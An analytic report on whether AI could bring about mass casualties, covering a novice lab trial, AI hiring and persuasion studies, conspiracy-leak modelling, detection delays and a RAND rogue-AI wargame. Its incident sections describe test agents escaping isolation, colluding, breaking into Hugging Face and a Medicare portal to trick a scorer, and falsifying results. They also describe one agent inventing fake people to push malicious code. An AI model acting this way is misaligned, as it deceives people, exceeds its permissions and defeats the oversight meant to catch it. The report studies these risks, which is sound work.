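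Researchers have also built more specialised biological and chemical tools. In 2022 a company that used AI to search for safe drugs reported that the same kind of software could propose thousands of highly toxic compounds within hours. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted by Bergen, replied that a list of chemicals is a long way from a working weapon, since drug companies generate such lists all the time and find very few candidates worth producing. In August 2026, according to CTC Sentinel, Stanford scientists announced they had designed 16 new viruses with AI and made them. None causes disease in people, and some might one day kill harmful bacteria. The experiment is stronger evidence than the list of chemicals because the scientists made the viruses, but they were experts in a well-equipped laboratory.

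### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Test scores suggest that AI should be a great help in the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of that generation would help beginners do laboratory work.

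The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They obtained versions of the models without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

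For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that represented the skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure of success was whether a participant completed all three central tasks.

| Completed all three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
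|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4 per cent | 18.8 per cent |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0 per cent | 12.0 per cent |
| Actual result | 5.2 per cent | 6.6 per cent |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate and the work to be much easier for everyone.

AI seemed to help more with some parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 per cent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

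After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI being a slight hindrance or with its more than doubling the success rate. They estimated a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helps at all. These results are less convincing than they would be if the researchers had committed to the analysis in advance.

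Participants with access to the AI thought less of it as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. This fits the theory of tacit knowledge, since it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading a description. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, and a beginner could not tell that they were wrong. That may explain much of the gap between the models' test scores and their usefulness in the laboratory.

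Another result suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than some people believe. More than half of the participants without AI learned cell culture in a few weeks, although biologists usually learn it from a mentor. Five beginners with no AI and no teacher completed all three central tasks. The barrier was high, but some people got past it using only the internet, at least in this simplified form.

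### Why the trial cannot settle the question

The most basic problem is that so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. It would have missed even a tripling about one time in four. The main result therefore rules out the kind of transformation the planners had assumed, but not a substantial benefit.

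The models in the trial are also out of date. The newest, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in the trial's last week, and the companies have released several generations since. People have become more practised at using AI, and developers have connected it to more tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the leading models. About 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, which suggests that they used only part of what it could do. But those who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

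The study was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. But the rules prohibited homework and help from other people, and participants had only eight weeks, whereas Aum's members worked for years.

The trial bears on Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that AI could raise the risk of an engineered pandemic by orders of magnitude. An increase of 1.4 times, or even 2.6 times, is far below that, so for the models of mid-2025 the best available evidence is against the argument. Testing it for the models of late 2026 would require running the trial again, preferably with more participants, and with simpler tasks so that more of them succeed.

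### What the developers say about their own models

The companies that build these models have become more cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, its rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was adding safeguards as a precaution.

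Anthropic had done something similar that May with Claude Opus 4. In one of its tests, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. This result contrasts with that of Hong's trial, which included the same model. Language models are good at tasks like writing plans, but a good plan may still fail if the person carrying it out has never worked in a laboratory.

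Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of these weapons. The second covers novel weapons, which could do far more harm. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the second threshold.

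This is a worrying judgement, and outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the details, but it also has a commercial interest in releasing the model. The Hong trial can't confirm or refute the claim, because it included no experts and no model from 2026.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than a hundred experts wrote for governments, is more cautious. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it concludes that AI can provide laboratory instructions and help solve experimental problems, but that it is very uncertain how much this raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers. Developers have added safeguards in response, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

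Those safeguards vary in quality. In a study described in CTC Sentinel, Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen of them provided information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the researchers called "real assistance". The study is useful evidence about refusals, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have carried out the advice, since the researchers assessed written answers.

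Bergen argues that the danger looks real rather than exaggerated because the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry, not politicians. This is not a strong argument, because although executives may sincerely fear their own products, warning that a model outperforms trained virologists also promotes the model. The warning he quotes, from the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, is about answering questions on laboratory procedures, and Hong's trial showed how far such answers can be from successful work.

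### Helping a novice and helping an expert team

Anthropic's two thresholds reflect two different dangers. Novices are numerous, but each has a very small chance of success. AI that helped them would mainly increase the number of people who might be able to cause harm. But a novice with good advice still lacks a laboratory, materials and practice, and the Hong trial suggests that lack of practice alone is enough to stop most people.

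An expert team already has most of these things. It knows which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so the errors that held back the novices affect it much less. It may also need help with only one or two steps. A team with a 90 per cent chance of completing each of four steps and a 10 per cent chance of completing the fifth would succeed less than 7 per cent of the time. If AI raised the chance at the fifth step to 50 per cent, the team would succeed about 33 per cent of the time. The same help would make almost no difference to a novice who was likely to fail at all the other steps.

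Expert teams could also try to make a disease worse than any found in nature, which may not have produced the worst one possible. Only people with real expertise could hope to do this, so help for experts is probably the greater concern for a global catastrophe, as opposed to an attack that kills thousands. The "well-resourced" attackers in Anthropic's judgement are among these experts.

But few such teams would want to cause a pandemic. States employ most of the experts, and a state that released a contagious disease could expect it to reach its own population. An apocalyptic group would not care about that, but it would have to recruit experts and keep them working together in secret, and would face the same problems as Aum. Ivins is the exception that worries specialists most, because an insider acting alone does not need to recruit anyone.

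No one has run an experiment like Hong's with hostile experts, and it is hard to imagine an ethical one that would resemble the real task. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up legitimate laboratory work by trained scientists, but they would then have to guess how much of any speedup would carry over to a small team working in secret.

### Defences that do not depend on what the attacker knows

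Some barriers remain even if AI makes everybody an expert. Many companies make genetic material to order for researchers, and they can screen both the order and the customer to keep dangerous material away from people who have no legitimate reason to want it. Screening restricts access, so an attacker can't get past it just by understanding more biology. That makes it especially valuable if AI is weakening the barrier of skill.

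Disease surveillance is meant to shorten the time between the first infections and the response. It includes doctors who report unusual cases, laboratories that identify them, and monitoring of waste water and travellers. Early discovery matters a lot because a contagious disease grows exponentially. With *R* = 2, an outbreak that starts with one case has about 32 new cases in the fifth round of infection and about 1,000 in the tenth.

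Vaccines, and measures such as isolation and better ventilation, bring down the number of people whom each patient infects. The outbreak shrinks once that number is below one. If a vaccine fully protects those who receive it and people mix evenly, the share of the population that needs to be immune is

1 − 1/*R*

For *R* = 2 this is half the population, and for *R* = 4 it is three quarters. Defenders do not have to protect every person individually, because each infection they prevent also prevents those that would have followed. For the same reason, an engineered disease would have difficulty reaching the very high death tolls in RAND's pathogen scenario as long as health services and governments kept working.

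These defences also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they are worth having whatever one thinks about AI. They work less well against some threats. A poison, or a disease such as anthrax that does not pass between people, may do its damage before surveillance can help, though it also stops spreading by itself. A contagious disease that spreads very fast would leave little time to produce a vaccine.

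AI can help the defenders too, for example by spotting unusual patterns in health data or by designing vaccines. But a lack of knowledge is often not the main cause of delay for them either. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after eleven months of trials and manufacturing, and by then more than 1.5 million people had died.

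## Could an AI get people or robots to do the physical work?

An AI that understood every step of an attack would still need people or robots to carry out the physical ones. It could write a program or move money by itself, but it could not pick up a parcel or work at a laboratory bench. Even an AI that controlled a factory's computers would need people to load the machines and clear jams.

An AI's helpers could be allies who share its aim, paid workers, people who misunderstand what they are doing, or robots. Any of them could do some harm, but mass harm is harder because it takes many tasks, done correctly, often over months or years. In that time, people may refuse, grow suspicious, make mistakes or tell somebody, and robots may break down or do the wrong thing.

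### Willing allies

A human ally who shares the AI's aim can use their own judgement when something goes wrong. But few people want most of humanity dead, and those who do aren't necessarily competent. Aum Shinrikyo had many believers, but its biological weapons programme still failed. An AI might choose its people better than the cult's leader did, but it would have few to choose from.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 would agree to help with something terrible, and one in 100 would report the request. An AI that approached strangers at random would need to ask about 10,000 people to find one helper, and by then about 100 people would have reported it. These rates are invented, and the police might dismiss many of the reports as spam. But as long as far more people would report the request than accept it, approaching more people would add reports much faster than helpers.

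More people might help an AI because they admired it or thought it would govern better than politicians do. They would help it take power but not commit a massacre, so an AI that planned to kill everyone, including them, would have to deceive them about its plan.

### Paid workers

A paid worker does not have to share an AI's aim or even know it. In February 2026 two software developers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent can search for a worker by place and skill, send instructions and release the payment, all through software. The jobs are mostly errands, such as collecting a package or photographing a building. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an agent's offer of $100 for holding up a sign saying an AI had paid for it, and says the platform is probably just a gimmick.

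At first RentAHuman offered hardly any work. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that more than 160,000 people had signed up but only 81 agents were posting jobs, or about 2,000 people per agent. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. By December 2026 the site was advertising more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, though this is the company's own figure and some of those people may not be ready to work. The company's entry in the directory of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists a staff of three and says current uses include "operational experiments like an AI-managed laundromat".

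The only detailed study so far, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), examined 303 jobs on the site and found that software had posted 32.7 per cent of them. It identified six kinds of abuse. It also showed that seven simple screening rules could have caught the most blatant cases while wrongly flagging fewer than 2 per cent of posts, but the site had no such screening.

The study shows that AI has a way to hire people and that almost nobody was checking when the researchers looked. It does not show that any AI has assembled a workforce for its own purposes, because software that posts a job may only be carrying out a person's plan.

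Errands are also a poor fit for mass harm. They are short and need little skill, and the employer can judge the result from a photograph. The most important work for a biological attack is long, skilled and hard to judge that way, and most beginners fail at it even with AI advice. Trained people could do it, but they usually want to know what a job is for, because their own safety and their licence to practise may depend on the answer.

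### Persuading people and deceiving them

An AI might get further by misleading people, and it would probably be good at talking to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again.

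The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

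The gap vanished when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with about 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted the effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at telling which claims were false. So the AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of its arguments rather than from any special insight into the person it was talking to.

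In the final experiment, the AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading them to help with a crime. The donation was legal, took a moment and came from money the participants had just received. An accomplice would have to act repeatedly and risk prison, and would have plenty of time to talk to family or friends. The AI also increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, so much of its advantage came from larger donations by people who would have given something anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation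 as low-stakes and note that their participants were volunteers who had chosen to have such conversations.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI could keep talking to the same person, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

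Deception can make this sort of persuasion unnecessary, because the task may look harmless to the person who does it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. He died soon afterwards, and both women said they had thought it was a prank for a television show. But the operation relied on a group of North Korean men who prepared the women in person, and police arrested both women within days. It also killed only one man. To kill thousands this way, an organiser would need either a great many such acts or a single act with a far more destructive weapon, which somebody would first have to make.

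### An agent with false identities

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive real people without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test, in which the agents had access to the real internet and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

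In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

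The case is only indirect evidence about physical work, because the agent was seeking approval for code. The person it approached was also well placed to resist, since maintainers routinely examine what strangers send them, whereas a courier has no reason to question a sealed box. One refusal also doesn't show how often people would refuse.

The test conditions contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. The model also often attacked in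 situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This makes it harder to dismiss the incident as a misunderstanding about what was real. Other companies' models produced similar results.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. So an AI may find other AIs willing to help it, but they couldn't do the physical work themselves either.

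### How long can many people keep a secret?

A helper who knows the purpose of the work might reveal it, on purpose or by accident. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this risk in order to test popular theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Let *N* be the number of people who know the secret and *p* the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

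*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Grimes treats *φ* as a constant rate of exposure, so the chance that the secret has come out within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*)

He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s surveillance of the internet; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million. He deliberately made the lowest estimate favorable to the conspirators by assuming that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about the surveillance.

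For a five-year plot that needs 1,000 people, all of whom know its purpose, the low rate gives a *φ* of about 0.004 and an *L* of 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2 per cent. At the high rate, *φ* is about 0.22 and *L* is 66 per cent.

| People who know the purpose | Chance of exposure in five years, low rate | Chance of exposure in five years, high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 1,000 | 2 per cent | 66 per cent |
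| 10,000 | 18 per cent | 99 per cent |

The range is too wide to tell whether a thousand people could keep such a secret. A plot to kill millions might well leak faster than a surveillance programme, mainly because the helpers and their families could be among the dead. But Grimes's data include only secrets that came out, which tends to make his leak rates too high.

The model has had technical problems as well. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for groups whose size changes:

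*L* = 1 − e^(−∫*φ*(*t*)d*t*)

The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, stayed the same. Another oddity is that *φ* can never exceed 1, so in the yearly version even a secret shared by millions takes three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counted by the week instead, and a conspiracy of about three million people reached that chance of exposure in 14 weeks. The model is more useful for comparing groups of different sizes than for predicting a date.

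The greatest weakness of Grimes's model for judging an AI's prospects is that helpers who do not know the AI's purpose cannot reveal it. Grimes counts towards *N* only people who know enough about the deception. If 950 of the 1,000 helpers thought they were doing ordinary work, *N* would fall to 50, and the chance of exposure at the high rate would drop from 66 per cent to 6 per cent. Keeping workers uninformed has worked on a very large scale. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know that they were helping to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who did know, passed the design to the Soviet Union.

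But uninformed workers make more mistakes. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were handling uranium in ways that could have caused a deadly accident, because nobody had explained the danger. The army had to tell them part of the secret before they could work safely. An AI would face the same choice between telling its helpers enough to do the job well and telling them so little that they couldn't reveal the plan. It would also lack advantages the army had, such as guards, censors and a war that made secrecy seem normal.

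### Robots

Unlike people, robots do not need persuading and cannot be shocked by what they are doing, but very few existing robots could replace a human helper. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Most of these are arms fixed to a factory floor, where they repeat movements that an engineer has set up.

Humanoid robots, which companies are designing to do many kinds of work, are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. Production was growing quickly, but even twenty times as many would be only 260,000 machines worldwide. In commercial trials that year, they mostly moved boxes or loaded parts in places that people had prepared for them. The maker of one household model planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it could not manage alone, so a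 person would be watching through the robot's cameras.

The reliability of the robots matters as much as their number. A robot that completes each action correctly 99 per cent of the time would finish a job of 200 actions without a mistake only about 13 per cent of the time. When a warehouse robot drops a box, a person can pick it up, but a robot in a secret laboratory would have to notice and correct its own mistakes without help, and it would need repairs if it broke down.

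These limits are likely to weaken, which worries Vermeer and colleagues at RAND. They count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots, and point out that these will greatly outnumber the federal officials and soldiers responsible for protecting Americans from them. If many robots share the same software, one flaw could give an attacker control of all of them at once. The researchers compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat because it would already be inside the home or workplace and have its owner's trust.

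An attacker who hijacked robots would not have to buy the machines, move them into place or explain their presence. RAND judges that a lone person with hijacked robots might cause a mass-casualty event and an organised group several, but that the worst outcomes would take a hostile state or an AI with comparable abilities.

The total number of robots makes the danger look greater than it is, though. A car can crash and a drone can drop something, but neither can do laboratory work or repair a power station. Hijacked vehicles might kill many people in a day, but they could not do the sustained work that a larger catastrophe would probably need. Shared software can also help the defenders, because the manufacturer can repair or disable every machine at once unless an attacker has taken over the update system.

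Vermeer and colleagues recommend requiring minimum levels of security, designing robots for particular jobs, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities in civilian machines. A robot that can only clean floors, for example, would be little use to a hostile AI. But buyers want versatile machines, and Vermeer and colleagues can think of few restrictions, if any, that would not put a country's robot makers at a disadvantage. They want governments to start on the rules before versatile robots are common, because it will probably be too late afterwards.

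### What if people hand over the hands?

An AI might not need to recruit, deceive or hijack its helpers, because governments and companies might give it control of them. A firm that let an AI run its warehouses would also give it control of the robots there and authority over the staff, who would take its instructions as coming from their employer. The firm would do this to save money, and its competitors might have to follow. Few managers value control over delivery schedules as much as leaders value control over the launch of nuclear weapons, so managers are less likely to guard it.

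Refusal is also less likely inside an institution. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed a scientist's instructions to give a stranger what appeared to be dangerous electric shocks. When the scientist gave the instructions by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed fully. Later researchers have argued that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. An AI giving instructions through a computer may have as little authority as the scientist on the telephone, but people might be more likely to obey if a foreman passed on its instructions in person.

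This argument is stronger than any story about an AI that hires an army online, because it relies on things businesses already want to do and doesn't require extraordinary deception. The need for human cooperation could therefore become a much weaker barrier even if AI became no more persuasive than it is now.

An owner who lets an AI run a business could take back control, at least until the business could no longer run without the system. Staff who move groceries all day on a computer's instructions would also notice an instruction to move something very different. To cause mass harm, an AI would need authority over places where dangerous work is normal, and most companies have no such places.

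Armies have soldiers and machines whose job is to carry out attacks, so an order to attack would not seem strange, and the people nearby would have less reason to question it. Maas and colleagues expected cost and production capacity to limit autonomous weapons in the near term, but a government that feared losing an arms race would accept the cost and pay to expand production.

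## Would preparations be noticed and stopped in time?

Each helper, robot and delivery in a physical plot gives somebody a chance to notice it. To stop the plot, people must notice such a sign, understand what it means, decide to intervene and act before the harm happens. If any one of these steps fails, the plot can still succeed.

Aum Shinrikyo's first sarin attack, in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in June 1994, is an example of failure at the second step. The attack was noticed because people died in their homes, but the police suspected a local man whose own wife was among the badly injured, and the cult attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later.

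### A race between two lengths of time

Let *T* be the time between the first sign that an outsider could notice and the harm itself, and let *n*, *u*, *d* and *a* be the times that people take to notice, understand, decide and act. They stop the plot if

*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*

Stopping a plot in time depends on how fast the response is relative to the plot. An agency that needs six months to respond is fast enough to stop a plot that takes three years, but not one that takes three days.

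A slow plot gives defenders more time to respond and also more chances to notice. Suppose that the chance of somebody noticing is *q* in each week, and that understanding, deciding and acting take *r* weeks together. Somebody then has to notice at least *r* weeks before the end, so if *T* is longer than *r* the chance of stopping the plot is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*T* − *r*)

If *T* is shorter than *r*, the chance is zero. The figures below are invented, and start from a *q* of 2 per cent and an *r* of four weeks, then improve one of the two.

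| Length of preparation | Chance of stopping it | If the weekly chance of notice doubles | If the response takes one week, not four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 6 months | 36 per cent | 59 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 2 years | 87 per cent | 98 per cent | 88 per cent |

Watching more closely helps far more than responding faster against a long plot, but it doesn't help against a very short one until the response is also faster. The figures for long plots are probably too high because the chances of detection in different weeks aren't independent, since a plot that has stayed hidden for a year is likely to be well hidden.

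Most routes to mass death include a slow stage. Making material for a nuclear bomb takes years, which gives inspectors time to detect it, and a secret biological programme takes months, during which any participant could reveal it. Other stages leave much less time to intervene. A false missile warning leaves only minutes, and once somebody has released a contagious disease, surveillance has to keep up with exponential growth. Breaking into computers is also fast, and it is the part of a plot that an AI could do without help.

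### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about delay comes from 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. In the best-documented case, between 11 and 13 July, agents running at OpenAI broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model could hack, with the usual safeguards off and in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

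Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that AI software revealed the intrusion by linking separate warning signs. To understand what had happened, staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the usual days. They had to switch models first, because the commercial ones refused to help with what looked like hacking. The intruders had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

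Hugging Face still did not know whose AI had attacked it, and neither did OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert started an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were looking at the same stolen credentials. That was nine days after the break-in began and twelve days after the agents first reached the internet.

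OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff correctly traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, closed the gaps they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

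The June alert came two weeks before the attack, so OpenAI had both the warning signs and the time to respond. It made the wrong decision because the leaders responsible for security did not understand how much it mattered that the agents were communicating. Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI would probably have started another. In July its staff did act, but they repaired the service without changing the agents' behaviour.

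Some of this is excusable because the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking looked normal. But staff in an army or a laboratory that handles diseases would have the same excuse.

### Weeks and months elsewhere

In other cases the delays were much longer.

| Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public |
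| An OpenAI model gets into an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August, by OpenAI | 10 September, to the government; late September, to the public |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Within days, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. The model obtained non-public statistics, though OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that the model had not reached any personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old test runs. It then emailed the government at a publicly listed address, twelve weeks after the breach.

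Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So the victim of a fairly simple break-in apparently did not know about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts revealed further delays in Canberra after OpenAI's email.

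Less is public about the Anthropic case. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Some of the break-ins happened as far back as April, so the public did not learn of the earliest ones for three to four months. Meta has also admitted that one of its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

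Three cases are too few for an average, and they are not a fair sample. They exclude break-ins that nobody has found, so typical delays may be longer than these. But attempts stopped within an hour rarely make the news, so typical delays may also be shorter. OpenAI has now warned more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of old records for other incidents. In the Medicare case, at least, OpenAI had held the evidence since June, but nobody had looked at it.

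### Agents that barely hid from people

None of these agents was trying to cause mass harm. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many of them had tasks they could not complete honestly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He pointed out that it had run every destructive command to the company's cloud provider only as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

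Even the models' motive took weeks to establish. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR published a different account on 26 August, after three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. People investigating a hostile AI would probably not have such good records, or six uninterrupted days to read them.

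The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But they worked hard to deceive the scorer. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials. When agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems, they could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to stay hidden could use the same skills against the people watching it, and the delays would then probably be longer than in 2026.

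OpenAI counters that these tests ran without the protections it gives its products. When it later applied its automatic review system to records from the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new test, the instructions and software of ordinary ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own results, and METR did not assess the safeguards. The results are encouraging for products but less so for new models, which exist inside a company before anyone else can use them, and which the company has to test with safeguards off to learn what they can do.

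The cases also involved no physical work, so nobody had to buy equipment, rent a building or risk neighbours noticing a smell. This makes them very weak evidence about whether a laboratory could operate unnoticed for a year, though they are good evidence about how quickly people respond to a digital intrusion.

### Fifty people and a robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, called Robot Insurgency, that RAND researchers ran in 2025 to find out what a government would do if the intruder were hostile, or might be. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, some very senior, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. For two hours they played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

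At the start, the players learned of an enormous cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, which took place a week later, the players heard that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents had not communicated with anybody, and their motives were unknown.

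In the first half, the players were held up by not knowing who was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China to join a coalition against the group. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. These responses conflicted, because a government can't easily prepare to fight a country while asking for its help. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached.

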